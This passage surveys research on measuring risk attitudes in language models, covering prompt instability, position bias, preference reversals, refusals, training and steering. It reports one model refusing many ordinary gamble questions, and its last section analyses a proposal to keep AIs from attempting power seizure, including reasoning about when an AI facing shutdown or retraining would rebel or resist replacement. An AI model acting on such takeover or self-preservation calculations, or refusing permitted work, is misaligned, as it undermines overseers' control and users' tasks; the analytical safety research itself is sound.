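The table gives the results in tokens for four frontier models. The first row is a standard deviation, and the other rows are gaps between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

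| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Higher numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the text beside the original table calls it the most stable. For the rewordings and added sentences, Mikaelson and colleagues leave out the 20% of results that vary most, so a single wording with a large effect might not show up. They did not compare answers with and without reasoning for these models, because reasoning can't be turned off in several of them.

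Showing the rows together or separately affects Opus 5's certainty equivalent about as much as who gets the tokens. Its certainty equivalent was 1.12 tokens lower when a person got the tokens than when Opus 5 did, and 1.50 lower than when another AI did. Changing only the layout moved it by 1.46 tokens. If a model had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 in one layout and 1.46 less in the other, its CRRA coefficient would rise from 0.07 to 0.24.

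The zeros partly reflect the spacing of the list. A model that always picks the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but always takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of 9.5. If a rewording moved its true certainty equivalent from 9.1 to 9.9, none of its choices would change. The result also covers only one small gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both became more cautious as the stakes rose, so a model can be almost perfectly stable across rewordings of one question and still have a different risk attitude at other stakes.

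A model can also be stable without being risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded some realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. When the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, the rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the rewording moved it by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the models started equally far from risk neutrality in both cases.

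### Older models and other wordings

Stability on this scale is recent. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested how much the answers of fifteen OpenAI models changed with answer format, order, layout and reasoning. The models covered five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Answers generally became more stable with each generation, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Mikaelson and colleagues can't explain a few exceptions around GPT-5.4.

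The smaller models did not move steadily towards risk neutrality. The mini model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.23 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while the nano model's fell from 8.97 to 7.06 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the risk-neutral value.

The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the rows together, and also when they wrote out their reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both conditions make the expected value easier to calculate. A study that asked an early model about each row separately, without written reasoning, would have found more risk aversion than one that showed it the whole list, as human experiments do. Differences between published results for early models may therefore come partly from how the questions were laid out.

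Buchanan and Foster found that wording can change which model looks most risk-averse. They presented their portfolio choices in the original wording, as a compact table, and in sentences with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". These are the estimates of β, their measure of risk aversion, for the seven open-weight models:

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
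|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse model with the original wording, but slightly less risk-averse than Gemma 4 with the compact table. If a portfolio's standard deviation rises from 30% to 35%, the average return must rise from 10% to about 15.2% to compensate Ministral according to the original estimate, but only to 11.6% according to the compact-table estimate. Llama 3.1 8B goes from second most risk-averse to almost risk-neutral. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-8B hardly change, so not all small models are this unstable.

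### Labels and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster also offered models a choice between two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A respondent who ignores labels and position should choose each half the time. They scored each model with

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 if the two labels are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.84, which corresponds to a split of roughly 58 to 42.

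In their main text, Buchanan and Foster say this bias has no economic consequence, because someone choosing between identical portfolios gets the same thing either way. But results in their appendix suggest that it can also affect choices between different portfolios. They swapped the positions of the two portfolios in each pair and counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally attractive.

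A price list measures the sure amount that is exactly as attractive as the gamble. Position therefore has the most influence in the rows that determine the certainty equivalent, where the two options are almost equally attractive.

Asking each question in both orders helps, but combining the answers can produce a number that describes neither order. Suppose a model switches at 8 tokens when the sure amount comes first and at 10 when the gamble comes first. The combined answers give a certainty equivalent of about 9. Between 8 and 10 tokens, the model takes the sure amount half the time, which looks like gradual switching even though the model switches sharply in each order. Mikaelson and colleagues account for order when they measure how gradually a model switches.

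Position bias can depend on the options, so estimating it once and subtracting it isn't enough. Qwen3-8B favoured the first position in one set of portfolio pairs and the second position in another.

Written reasoning did not remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves before choosing, and the bias grew in all four. Llama 3.1 8B's bias towards the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. Given two equally good portfolios, it would choose the first 93% of the time instead of 54%. Reasoning also made three of the models respond much more strongly to the portfolios, but the bias grew proportionally more.

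Another test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B on return and risk. Under the softmax formula, the ratio of P(A) to P(B) depends only on the scores of A and B, so a third option should leave it unchanged. But the third option's description is part of the prompt and can alter the other two scores. Adding it changed the odds between A and B in every model. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest average change, equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 in the odds. Gemma 4 had the largest, equivalent to a factor of about 15, which would turn an even split into 94 to 6.

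This matters for a price list that shows all its rows at once. A model deciding whether to take a sure 9 tokens also sees offers of 5, 6, 7 and 8, which are worse than 9 but might still affect its answer. This is a plausible reason why layout affects Opus 5's answers so much, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

Layout can also matter mainly at ties, where both options have the same expected value. Marks and Vollberg asked GPT-5 nano about gambles singly, with memory, and jointly. In all three formats, it gambled at least 98% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and less than 1% of the time when it had the lower. At ties, it gambled 14% of the time when asked singly, 20% with memory and 44% jointly. On a price list that includes the tie, a change like this could move the certainty equivalent by a fraction of a row even if the model's other choices stayed the same.

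### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The versions of the question so far all ask for a choice, but an experimenter can also ask for a price, and the two kinds of answer can conflict. An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 both have an expected value of $8. Under CRRA, choosing the first implies an r above 0, but putting a higher price on the second implies an r below 0. People often do both, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic called a preference reversal.

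A preregistered experiment tested for the same conflict in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and gave a selling price for each. They often chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher.

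Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the chance that the model prices the safer gamble higher. If we pair a random choice with a random set of prices, they disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term is the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher. The inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest.

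The first figure is less damning than it looks, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. Random answers would produce the classic reversal and its opposite equally often, but at the lowest settings the classic reversal accounted for 38.9 percentage points and its opposite for only 9.5.

Some disagreement is also unavoidable however we pair the answers. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the pairs must conflict. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. The rest of the disagreement, which could come from unlucky pairing, fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6. More reasoning removed most of the noise but only about a fifth of the conflict between the typical choice and the typical price.

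Even that remaining conflict doesn't prove that the models lack stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices and prices can differ simply because one is noisier than the other. The paper requires only that a respondent with stable preferences favour the same gamble more than half the time under both methods. A model that favoured the safer gamble in 95% of its choices and 60% of its prices would meet that requirement despite the large gap.

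In 747 human experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the overall shares of safe choices and safe valuations were usually compatible with stable preferences. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of cases. Choices were more risk-averse in about half of the cases, and valuations were more risk-averse in the other half.

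Language models suit this test well because an experimenter can repeat each question many times. If a model chooses the safer gamble in most conversations that ask for a choice, but prices the riskier one higher in most that ask for prices, noise of this kind can't explain the result. The average inconsistency doesn't show how many of the 28 pairs showed this pattern.

The conflict between prices and choices is a particular problem for certainty equivalents because a certainty equivalent is a price. If a model has a certainty equivalent of $7 for one gamble and $6 for another, we expect it to choose the first. Every method of ranking gambles by their certainty equivalents relies on this expectation, even if it makes no assumption about the shape of utility. Replacing r with a simpler score therefore does not help if the model prices one gamble higher but chooses the other.

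It is unclear how much this problem affects price lists. In the experiment, models named prices, while each row of a price list offers a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The gambles also had very unequal odds, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues use even odds. A direct test would use price lists to value two gambles, then ask the model to choose between them.

### Sudden and gradual switching

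Two models with the same certainty equivalent can differ greatly in how consistently they choose. Suppose both have a certainty equivalent of 7 tokens. One always gambles when the sure amount is 6 tokens and always takes the sure amount when it is 8. The other takes a sure 5 tokens 27% of the time, and still gambles 27% of the time when the sure amount is 9. The certainty equivalent predicts almost all of the first model's choices but is often wrong about the second's.

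For a logistic curve with slope β₁, the range over which the share of sure choices rises from 25% to 75% has a width of

2 ln 3 / |β₁|.

A slope of 1 per token gives a width of about 2.2 tokens, and the second model's slope of 0.5 gives a width of 4.4. Human choices usually change gradually. Among current language models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several tests, while the others rarely did.

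Sharp switching can widen a confidence interval. When the models choose for themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval runs from 9.02 to 9.98 tokens and Opus 5's from 8.96 to 9.20. Opus 5's preference appears more precisely measured, although the model was less stable in every row of the stability table. Its mixed answers near 9 tokens show where the curve crosses 50%, whereas Sol's uniform answers show only that the crossing is somewhere between 9 and 10.

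More repeats would narrow the interval for a model that switches gradually. With a slope of 1 and sure amounts one token apart, 50 repeats per row give a margin of about 0.28 tokens either way, and 5,000 would give about 0.03. But the interval only describes answers to that exact prompt, so a narrow one is not evidence of a lasting trait. Opus 5's interval is 0.24 tokens wide, yet reversing the order of the options moves its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens.

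### What temperature does to repeated answers

The experimenter also controls part of the variation between repeats by setting the sampling temperature. In the softmax formula, the temperature divides the difference between two options' scores. Halving the temperature doubles the slope of the choice curve and halves its width, without moving the 50% point. A model with a width of 2.2 tokens at a temperature of 1 would have a width of 1.1 at 0.5. This scaling is exact only when the answer is a single text token. If the model reasons first, the temperature also affects the reasoning, so the certainty equivalent itself can move.

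Using the same temperature for every model doesn't make their choices equally noisy. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, increasing a portfolio's value by one unit raises its logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B but only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1, Gemma will therefore choose the better portfolio much more reliably than Llama.

Raising the temperature may do little if the model strongly favours one answer. If the leading option is 10 logits ahead, the model still chooses it 99% of the time at a temperature of 2. With a lead of 2 logits, the share falls from 88% at a temperature of 1 to 73% at 2. This may explain why studies disagree about the effect of temperature. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which examines how people and a model interpret words such as "only", found that the model's answers stayed almost the same at temperatures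 from 0 to 2. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeated nine laboratory experiments with models, found that higher temperatures could spread out their answers and bring them closer to the human range. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, at least for commercially hosted models.

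Repeated runs of one model therefore can't replace a sample of people, whose answers vary because of different preferences as well as noise. Jia and colleagues treated 300 runs as 300 people, so the standard deviation of r partly reflected the temperature setting. Even if they had raised the temperature until the spread matched the human one, the runs would not have had 300 different risk attitudes.

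Varying the prompt is more informative than repeating the same prompt more times. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* combines two option orders with three instructions about explaining the answer, so each question has six versions. The spread of answers across versions shows how much a result depends on choices the experimenter could easily have made differently.

### Refusals

Sometimes a model refuses to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues left out Claude Opus 5.5 because of its refusals, which went well beyond the token questions. It refused 70% of the time in scenarios about AI systems, 33% of the time in scenarios about people, and up to a third of the time on plain gambles with no story. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused in about 18,000 questions each.

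Refusals seem to depend more on the wording than on the decision. In the scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues could not investigate further, because refusals from the safety filter come with no explanation.

Dropping the refusals and analysing the remaining answers would undo the balance between the two orders. With 25 questions in each order, about 3 answers would remain from the gamble-first version and 25 from the other. About nine-tenths of the data would come from one order, so any position bias would shift the certainty equivalent.

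A refusal is not a choice of the sure amount either. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion" because it refused so often, but a model that refuses to choose has not given up any expected value to avoid a gamble. Treating refusals as missing data and calculating how much they could change the result is safer. Suppose a model refuses 69% of the time on some row, as Opus 5.5 did on average when choosing for a person, and takes the sure amount in 60% of the answers it does give. If it had always answered, its share of sure choices could have been anywhere from 19% to 88%. With that much uncertainty on every row, we can't tell where the curve crosses 50%.

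Models that never refuse outright can still give invalid answers. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. An analyst who looks only at the valid answers won't see this, so a study should report the share of invalid answers for each row and each order.

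## Calculation, imitation or preference: evidence from reasoning and training

A model that chooses a sure 8 tokens over a 50% chance of 20 could have reached that answer in several ways. It might calculate that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and then produce a reason to accept 2 fewer. It might imitate people, who usually prefer the sure amount, or give the answer it predicts its user would give. Or training might have given it its own attitude to risk, which would affect other decisions too.

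These explanations can all be partly true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions. If a model calculates, its answers should drift from the expected value when the arithmetic gets harder. If it imitates, its answers should change with what it reads about other people. If it has a preference, the same caution should appear in tasks that look nothing like a price list.

### What models write about expected value

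Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are so stable because they calculate. Rewording a question may change a judgement, but it doesn't change the result of a calculation. To check, they studied the written replies of an older and a newer model from each of seven families, in the realistic scenarios and in the token task where the tokens were worth money. They collected all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those in which it chose the higher one.

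Two language models from developers outside the seven families then classified the reasons in each reply. These judges received the question, the reply, the option chosen and the expected values, but not the identity of the model that wrote the reply. Mikaelson and colleagues kept a category only if the judges' agreement was well above chance, and a third model settled most of the remaining disagreements.

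The older models could do the arithmetic. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies where they chose against expected value. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

The scenario mattered less in the newer models' replies. It outweighed the numbers more often for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 than for their successors. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose in all seven families, and OpenAI's rose from 35% to 93%. An older model might discuss the pension fund's retirees and still pick the option with the higher average, while its successor usually picks it without discussing them.

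The ability to calculate doesn't determine the switch point, because a model also needs a rule for what to do with the result. Claude Opus 5, for instance, noted in one reply that the riskier option had the higher expected return, then chose the sure return because the pension fund owed teachers fixed pensions and couldn't easily recover from a bad decade.

Models can also calculate different things. In 82 replies, 74 of them about the pension fund, the model worked out a quantity specific to the problem instead of the plain average. The risky fund's two possible returns, 12% and 2% a year, average 7%. GPT-5.6 instead calculated expected wealth at the end of the decade,

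0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16,

which is what a sure return of about 8.0% a year would produce. A model that maximises expected wealth will therefore turn down a sure 7.5%, and an analyst who scores it against the 7% average will call it risk-seeking. Expected log wealth gives a certainty equivalent of about 6.9%, so a model that uses it will look slightly risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues' first screening marked these replies as arithmetic errors.

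All this evidence concerns what models write, which may not be what produces their choices. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' explanations are often unfaithful, and a model could settle on the sure amount first and justify it afterwards. The judges also knew which option the model had chosen, which may have made its stated reason seem more decisive than it was. A stronger test would be to change "the expected value is 10" to "the expected value is 8" partway through a reply and let the model finish. If the switch point then fell by about 2 tokens, the calculation would be helping to determine the choice.

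### Models trained to reason

Comparing models with different training avoids relying on the models' explanations of their choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested 20 models and 360 people on three basic pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording, the kind of explanation requested and whether the amounts were gains or losses. For each version of a question, the study recorded how often a model chose a given gamble. It then measured how closely each model's pattern of choices matched those of other models, of people, and of an agent that always picks the higher expected payoff.

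The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are built to reason at length, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff agent. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. Neither group's answers were much like people's. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, with a correlation of 0.42.

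Some developers release both a conversational and a reasoning version of a model, so the researchers could compare the two. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. The exponent describes the curvature of the value function, with 1 meaning a straight line. The other two columns show how consistently the model chose the option that the formula ranked higher. The fitting program capped consistency at 1,000.

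| Model | Exponent | Consistency, gains | Consistency, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational | 0.84 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 0.85 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B, conversational | 0.94 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.87 | 726 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 181 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.86 | 832 | 711 |
| Olmo-3-7B, conversational | 0.88 | 215 | 121 |
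| Olmo-3-7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first three model pairs, the reasoning version is far more consistent, but the exponent hardly differs between the two versions. The difference in consistency is more reliable than the exponents, because three pairs of gambles can't determine a curve, and another version of the formula changed the exponent for the human participants from 0.87 to 0.04. If the exponents are right, reasoning models are better at acting on much the same valuation, and have not become less risk-averse.

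The researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the groups. That is plausible, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways. For example, a reasoning model usually writes much more before it answers, and this extra text, rather than the training, could explain the difference in choices. Olmo's developers also released versions of the model from each later stage of its training. Neither training on pairs of better and worse answers nor a final stage of reinforcement learning had a systematic effect on these choices. The researchers suspect that the two versions diverge earlier, when the model learns to copy example answers.

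In another part of the experiment, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of its probabilities, so they had to estimate the odds before calculating. As the calculation account predicts, every leading model moved away from expected-payoff choices. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, but the conversational models moved a long way. Text length doesn't seem to be the cause, since many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

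Asking conversational models for a one-sentence explanation generally brought their choices closer to expected payoff than asking for a mathematical one. This result fits the calculation account less well, since a mathematical explanation should help most if these models fail because they don't calculate. The researchers suggest that models without mathematical training merely write more when asked for mathematics. They did not control whether a model explained itself before or after choosing, and an explanation given afterwards can't improve the choice.

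### Copying what people do

*Mimicry without understanding* tested imitation by telling models how other people had behaved. The prompt described an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin flips that paid $6 on one side and lost between $2 and $7 on the other. In one version most people refused to risk $4 or more, and in the other most accepted losses of up to $6. The model then had to accept or reject the same coin flips. The study used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old, and ran each version in 100 separate conversations per model.

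In a further experiment, the model first read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, which put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The table shows the average λ of the models' own choices after reading the reviews with the highest and lowest estimates, along with the results for the invented experiment.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
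| 10,583 people, loss-averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people, loss-averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people, gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people, gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority almost row by row. Under the study's scoring rule, accepting a $3 loss and refusing a $4 loss gives a λ of 1.75, while accepting $6 and refusing $7 gives 0.93. Qwen's average was very close to 1.75 after it read about the loss-averse people and very close to 0.93 after it read about the gain-seeking people. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but kept accepting many flips that the loss-averse majority had refused. The number of people in the experiment made no significant difference to either model, although 43 people are much weaker evidence than 10,583.

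The models also copied people whose reported behaviour revealed no preference. The researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one of each was worth the same. They added that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models still became more willing to take a sure payment in Tenits, and GPT-4o wrote in every conversation that people preferred Tenits. The effect shrank when following the supposed preference meant accepting half the expected value.

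The experiment with the reviews is weaker evidence because its prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which was a summary of how strongly people dislike losses. A model that then refused a favourable coin flip may have been following instructions. The invented experiment is a better test because it gave no such instruction, but its effect is fragile. When GPT-4o judged all the coin flips together instead of one at a time, the two versions produced different answers only where the gain equalled the loss and imitation therefore did not lower the expected payoff.

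These experiments show what a model does with human results in its prompt. It is harder to test whether it does the same with results in its training data. Holt and Laury's list, Tversky and Kahneman's gambles and many thousands of human answers are all public, so a model's training data probably covers them. Mikaelson and colleagues consider questions about money especially likely to bring out human attitudes for this reason, and they chose tokens partly to avoid this effect. The gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* resemble the classic ones without duplicating them, so that models could not recall the answers.

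Exposure doesn't always lead to imitation, though. In Hartley and colleagues' test, GPT-4o reasoned before answering, and its median answers to Tversky and Kahneman's gambles nearly always matched the expected value, even though the answers of their student subjects have been in print since 1992. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why leading models become more cautious as hypothetical stakes rise, because Holt and Laury's subjects did so only when the money was real. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest either that the models are copying paid participants even though the task is unpaid, or that safety training has taught them to be more careful when more is at stake.

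A model might also be answering for an imagined user, as Llama 4 Maverick seems to. In its written reasoning about bare dollar gambles, it treated the decision-maker's risk attitude as unknown and picked a default, either risk-averse or neutral depending on the stakes. Once a scenario specified who was deciding and why, its certainty equivalents were close to risk-neutral almost everywhere. A CRRA coefficient fitted to its caution on the bare gambles would therefore describe its assumption about an unspecified person.

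### Training a model to be cautious

If a model has a risk attitude of its own, it should show the same attitude in different tasks, and training that changes it in one task should change it in others. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested for both. They gave 50 models five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In the first task, models described their attitude to risk in words, and in the second they rated it from 0 to 10.

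The other three tasks involved money. In one, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet everything. Another task offered six gambles that became riskier from A to F. A CRRA agent moves from D to E when r falls below about 0.5, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between E and F. In the last task, the model divided money between a stock fund and government bonds.

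Ouyang and colleagues report that each model had a stable "risk persona". When the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100, the models kept roughly the same ranking from most to least cautious. In the stock-fund task, the ranking at the original stakes explained 73% and 95% of the variation in the rankings at the higher stakes, but in the other two tasks it explained between 45% and 64%. A stable ranking is also weak evidence that each model's attitude to risk is stable, because the ranking would stay the same if every model halved its bets at the higher stakes.

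Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether safety training was the cause. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on 178 questions with answers meant to be harmless, helpful or honest, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. None of the examples they describe involves gambling or investment. Afterwards the models took less risk, even when prompted to be risk-loving. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

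This is good evidence that caution can be a by-product of training for something else. It is less clear that the training changed how the models value risk. Many of the example answers are refusals to do something dangerous, and a model that learns to prefer whatever sounds safe would also bet less. The finding doesn't explain the overall trend. Most newer models have had extensive safety training, yet Mikaelson and colleagues find them closer to risk-neutral than their predecessors. Training for reasoning may counteract the caution, and the net effect could differ between companies.

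Buchanan and Foster trained for a risk attitude directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match their formula for the value of a portfolio, once with a risk-aversion parameter β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and once with 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, the formula gives a target for the gap between the scores of the answers A and B,

κ(Δμ − βΔR),

where Δμ is the difference in average return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², and κ sets how decisive the model should be. Training reduced the squared distance between the model's actual gap and this target.

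On portfolio pairs that the models had not seen in training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.004560. With the standard errors Buchanan and Foster report, both targets lie just outside the 95% confidence intervals, not inside them as they write, but the misses are too small to matter. To offset a rise in a portfolio's standard deviation from 30% to 35%, the average return had to rise from 10% to about 13.8% for the original model. It had to rise to 11.6% for the more cautious of the two trained models, almost exactly as intended, and to barely more than 10% for the other.

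Fine-tuning also made the model far more decisive and almost removed its bias when choosing between identical portfolios, so this instability isn't built into language models. But training and testing used the same kind of question, the same formula and the same single-letter answers, so a model could pass by learning a rule about two percentages. Nobody has shown that the trained model would also switch earlier on a price list, or keep its risk attitude when it reasons at length.

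### Changing the attitude from inside

A different method changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used it on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They first measured the model's preferences among gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. In one version, the model gave a price it would pay to play each gamble. In the other, it chose between two gambles, and the chosen one was then paired with a new random gamble, for 3,000 rounds.

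They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it judged how appealing each gamble was. They used regression to find the weighted combination of activations that best predicted the measured preferences, and those weights form a "steering vector". Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should make the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting a multiple should make it less willing.

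It worked on four new choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, whichever way the preferences had been measured. A vector made more simply, from the difference between words like "danger" and "safety", had little effect on these choices. The correlation between the two successful vectors was −0.63 in the model's first layer but 0.64 by layer 41, so near the output the stated prices and the choices seem to draw on some of the same internal information.

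The effects went beyond gambling. The vectors changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, including bungee jumping and betting on horses, and what it wrote about them. It called cheating in an exam "absolutely wrong" when steered towards caution, and "a weak move" when steered towards risk with the vector based on prices.

This is the best evidence so far that a measured certainty equivalent is connected to something inside a model that also affects other behaviour, but it is unclear what that something is. Zhu and colleagues derived the vector from the model's prices for the gambles, not from the gap between price and expected value. Buyers will pay more for a 90% chance of $100 than for a 10% chance whatever their attitude to risk, so the vector may partly reflect how good a gamble is, and adding it may simply make gambles look better.

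The remarks about cheating also suggest something broader than risk. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on ethics and found that they gambled less, while Zhu and colleagues made a model more inclined to gamble and found that it judged wrongdoing less harshly. Both results would make sense if models represent financial and moral caution as related. In that case, a low certainty equivalent might reflect a general caution that no utility function over money would describe well.

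### Risk aversion as a safety measure

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill propose a plan to keep badly motivated AIs from gambling on power, which depends on risk aversion being trainable. The plan uses CARA, and the choice of utility function matters much more there than on a $10 price list.

Suppose an AI could attempt to seize $1 billion, and failure would leave it with whatever it has now. The table shows the smallest sure payment that would persuade it not to try.

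| Chance of success | CARA, α = 0.01 | CRRA, r = 0.5, owning nothing | CRRA, r = 2, owning $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | $10 million | $111 |
| 50% | $69 | $250 million | $1,000 |
| 90% | $230 | $810 million | $9,000 |
| 99% | $461 | $980 million | $99,000 |

With an r of 0.5, the payment grows in proportion to the prize, so no affordable salary would persuade the AI to give up a chance at controlling a large economy. A higher r puts a ceiling on the payment, but the ceiling rises with the AI's wealth. If the AI in the last column owned $1 million instead of $1,000, it would want about $1 million to give up an even chance at the prize. The developer would have to know what the AI counts as its own, and would have to pay more as the AI earned more. Under CARA, the payment doesn't depend on the AI's wealth or on the size of a very large prize.

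For an enormous prize and a probability of success p, the CARA payment is

c = −ln(1 − p)/α.

The amount rises slowly, by about $230 for each tenfold fall in the chance of failure when α is 0.01, but it has no upper limit as p approaches 1. An AI that is certain of success faces no gamble, so risk aversion gives it no reason to hold back. The proposal therefore protects best against AIs that are strong enough to try something but not to be sure of success.

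The AI must also trust its employer. If it thinks the payment will arrive only with probability q, it prefers to cooperate when

q(1 − e^(−αc)) > p.

The term in brackets is always less than 1, so no salary can work if the AI thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as the company is to pay. At $500 and a q of 90%, the AI would rebel once its chance of success passed about 89%. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it may see rebellion as the safer option. Companies could make their promises more credible, for instance by building a record of keeping them, but this depends on law and institutions as much as on training.

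Risk aversion could also make an AI less useful. An AI that accepts $69 instead of a 50% chance of $1,000 would be a terrible investment manager. To be useful, it would have to be risk-averse with its own resources but not with its client's money. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token test, all five models that treated a person's tokens differently from their own did the opposite and were more cautious with the person's.

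The scheme also assumes that an AI wants resources. If it has some other goal, such as preventing its own replacement, it will want money only insofar as money serves that goal, and its aversion to financial risk may not affect how it pursues the goal by other means.

The hardest question to answer by experiment is whether training at ordinary stakes would carry over to enormous ones. An experimenter can ask a model about $1 billion but can't give it a real chance of seizing the money. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, by Dhoot and colleagues, addresses the training side of this question. Buchanan and Foster trained and tested their models on the same narrow range of returns, and the largest sum in Ouyang and colleagues' tasks was $10,000.

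Price lists could at least detect failed training. A model that has learned CARA with an α of 0.01 should value a 50% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $1 billion at the same $69. If the certainty equivalent instead keeps rising with the prize, the training has not produced the intended risk attitude, even in the model's stated choices. In the stakes test, no current model's certainty equivalents came close to levelling off.

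### From stated choices to conduct

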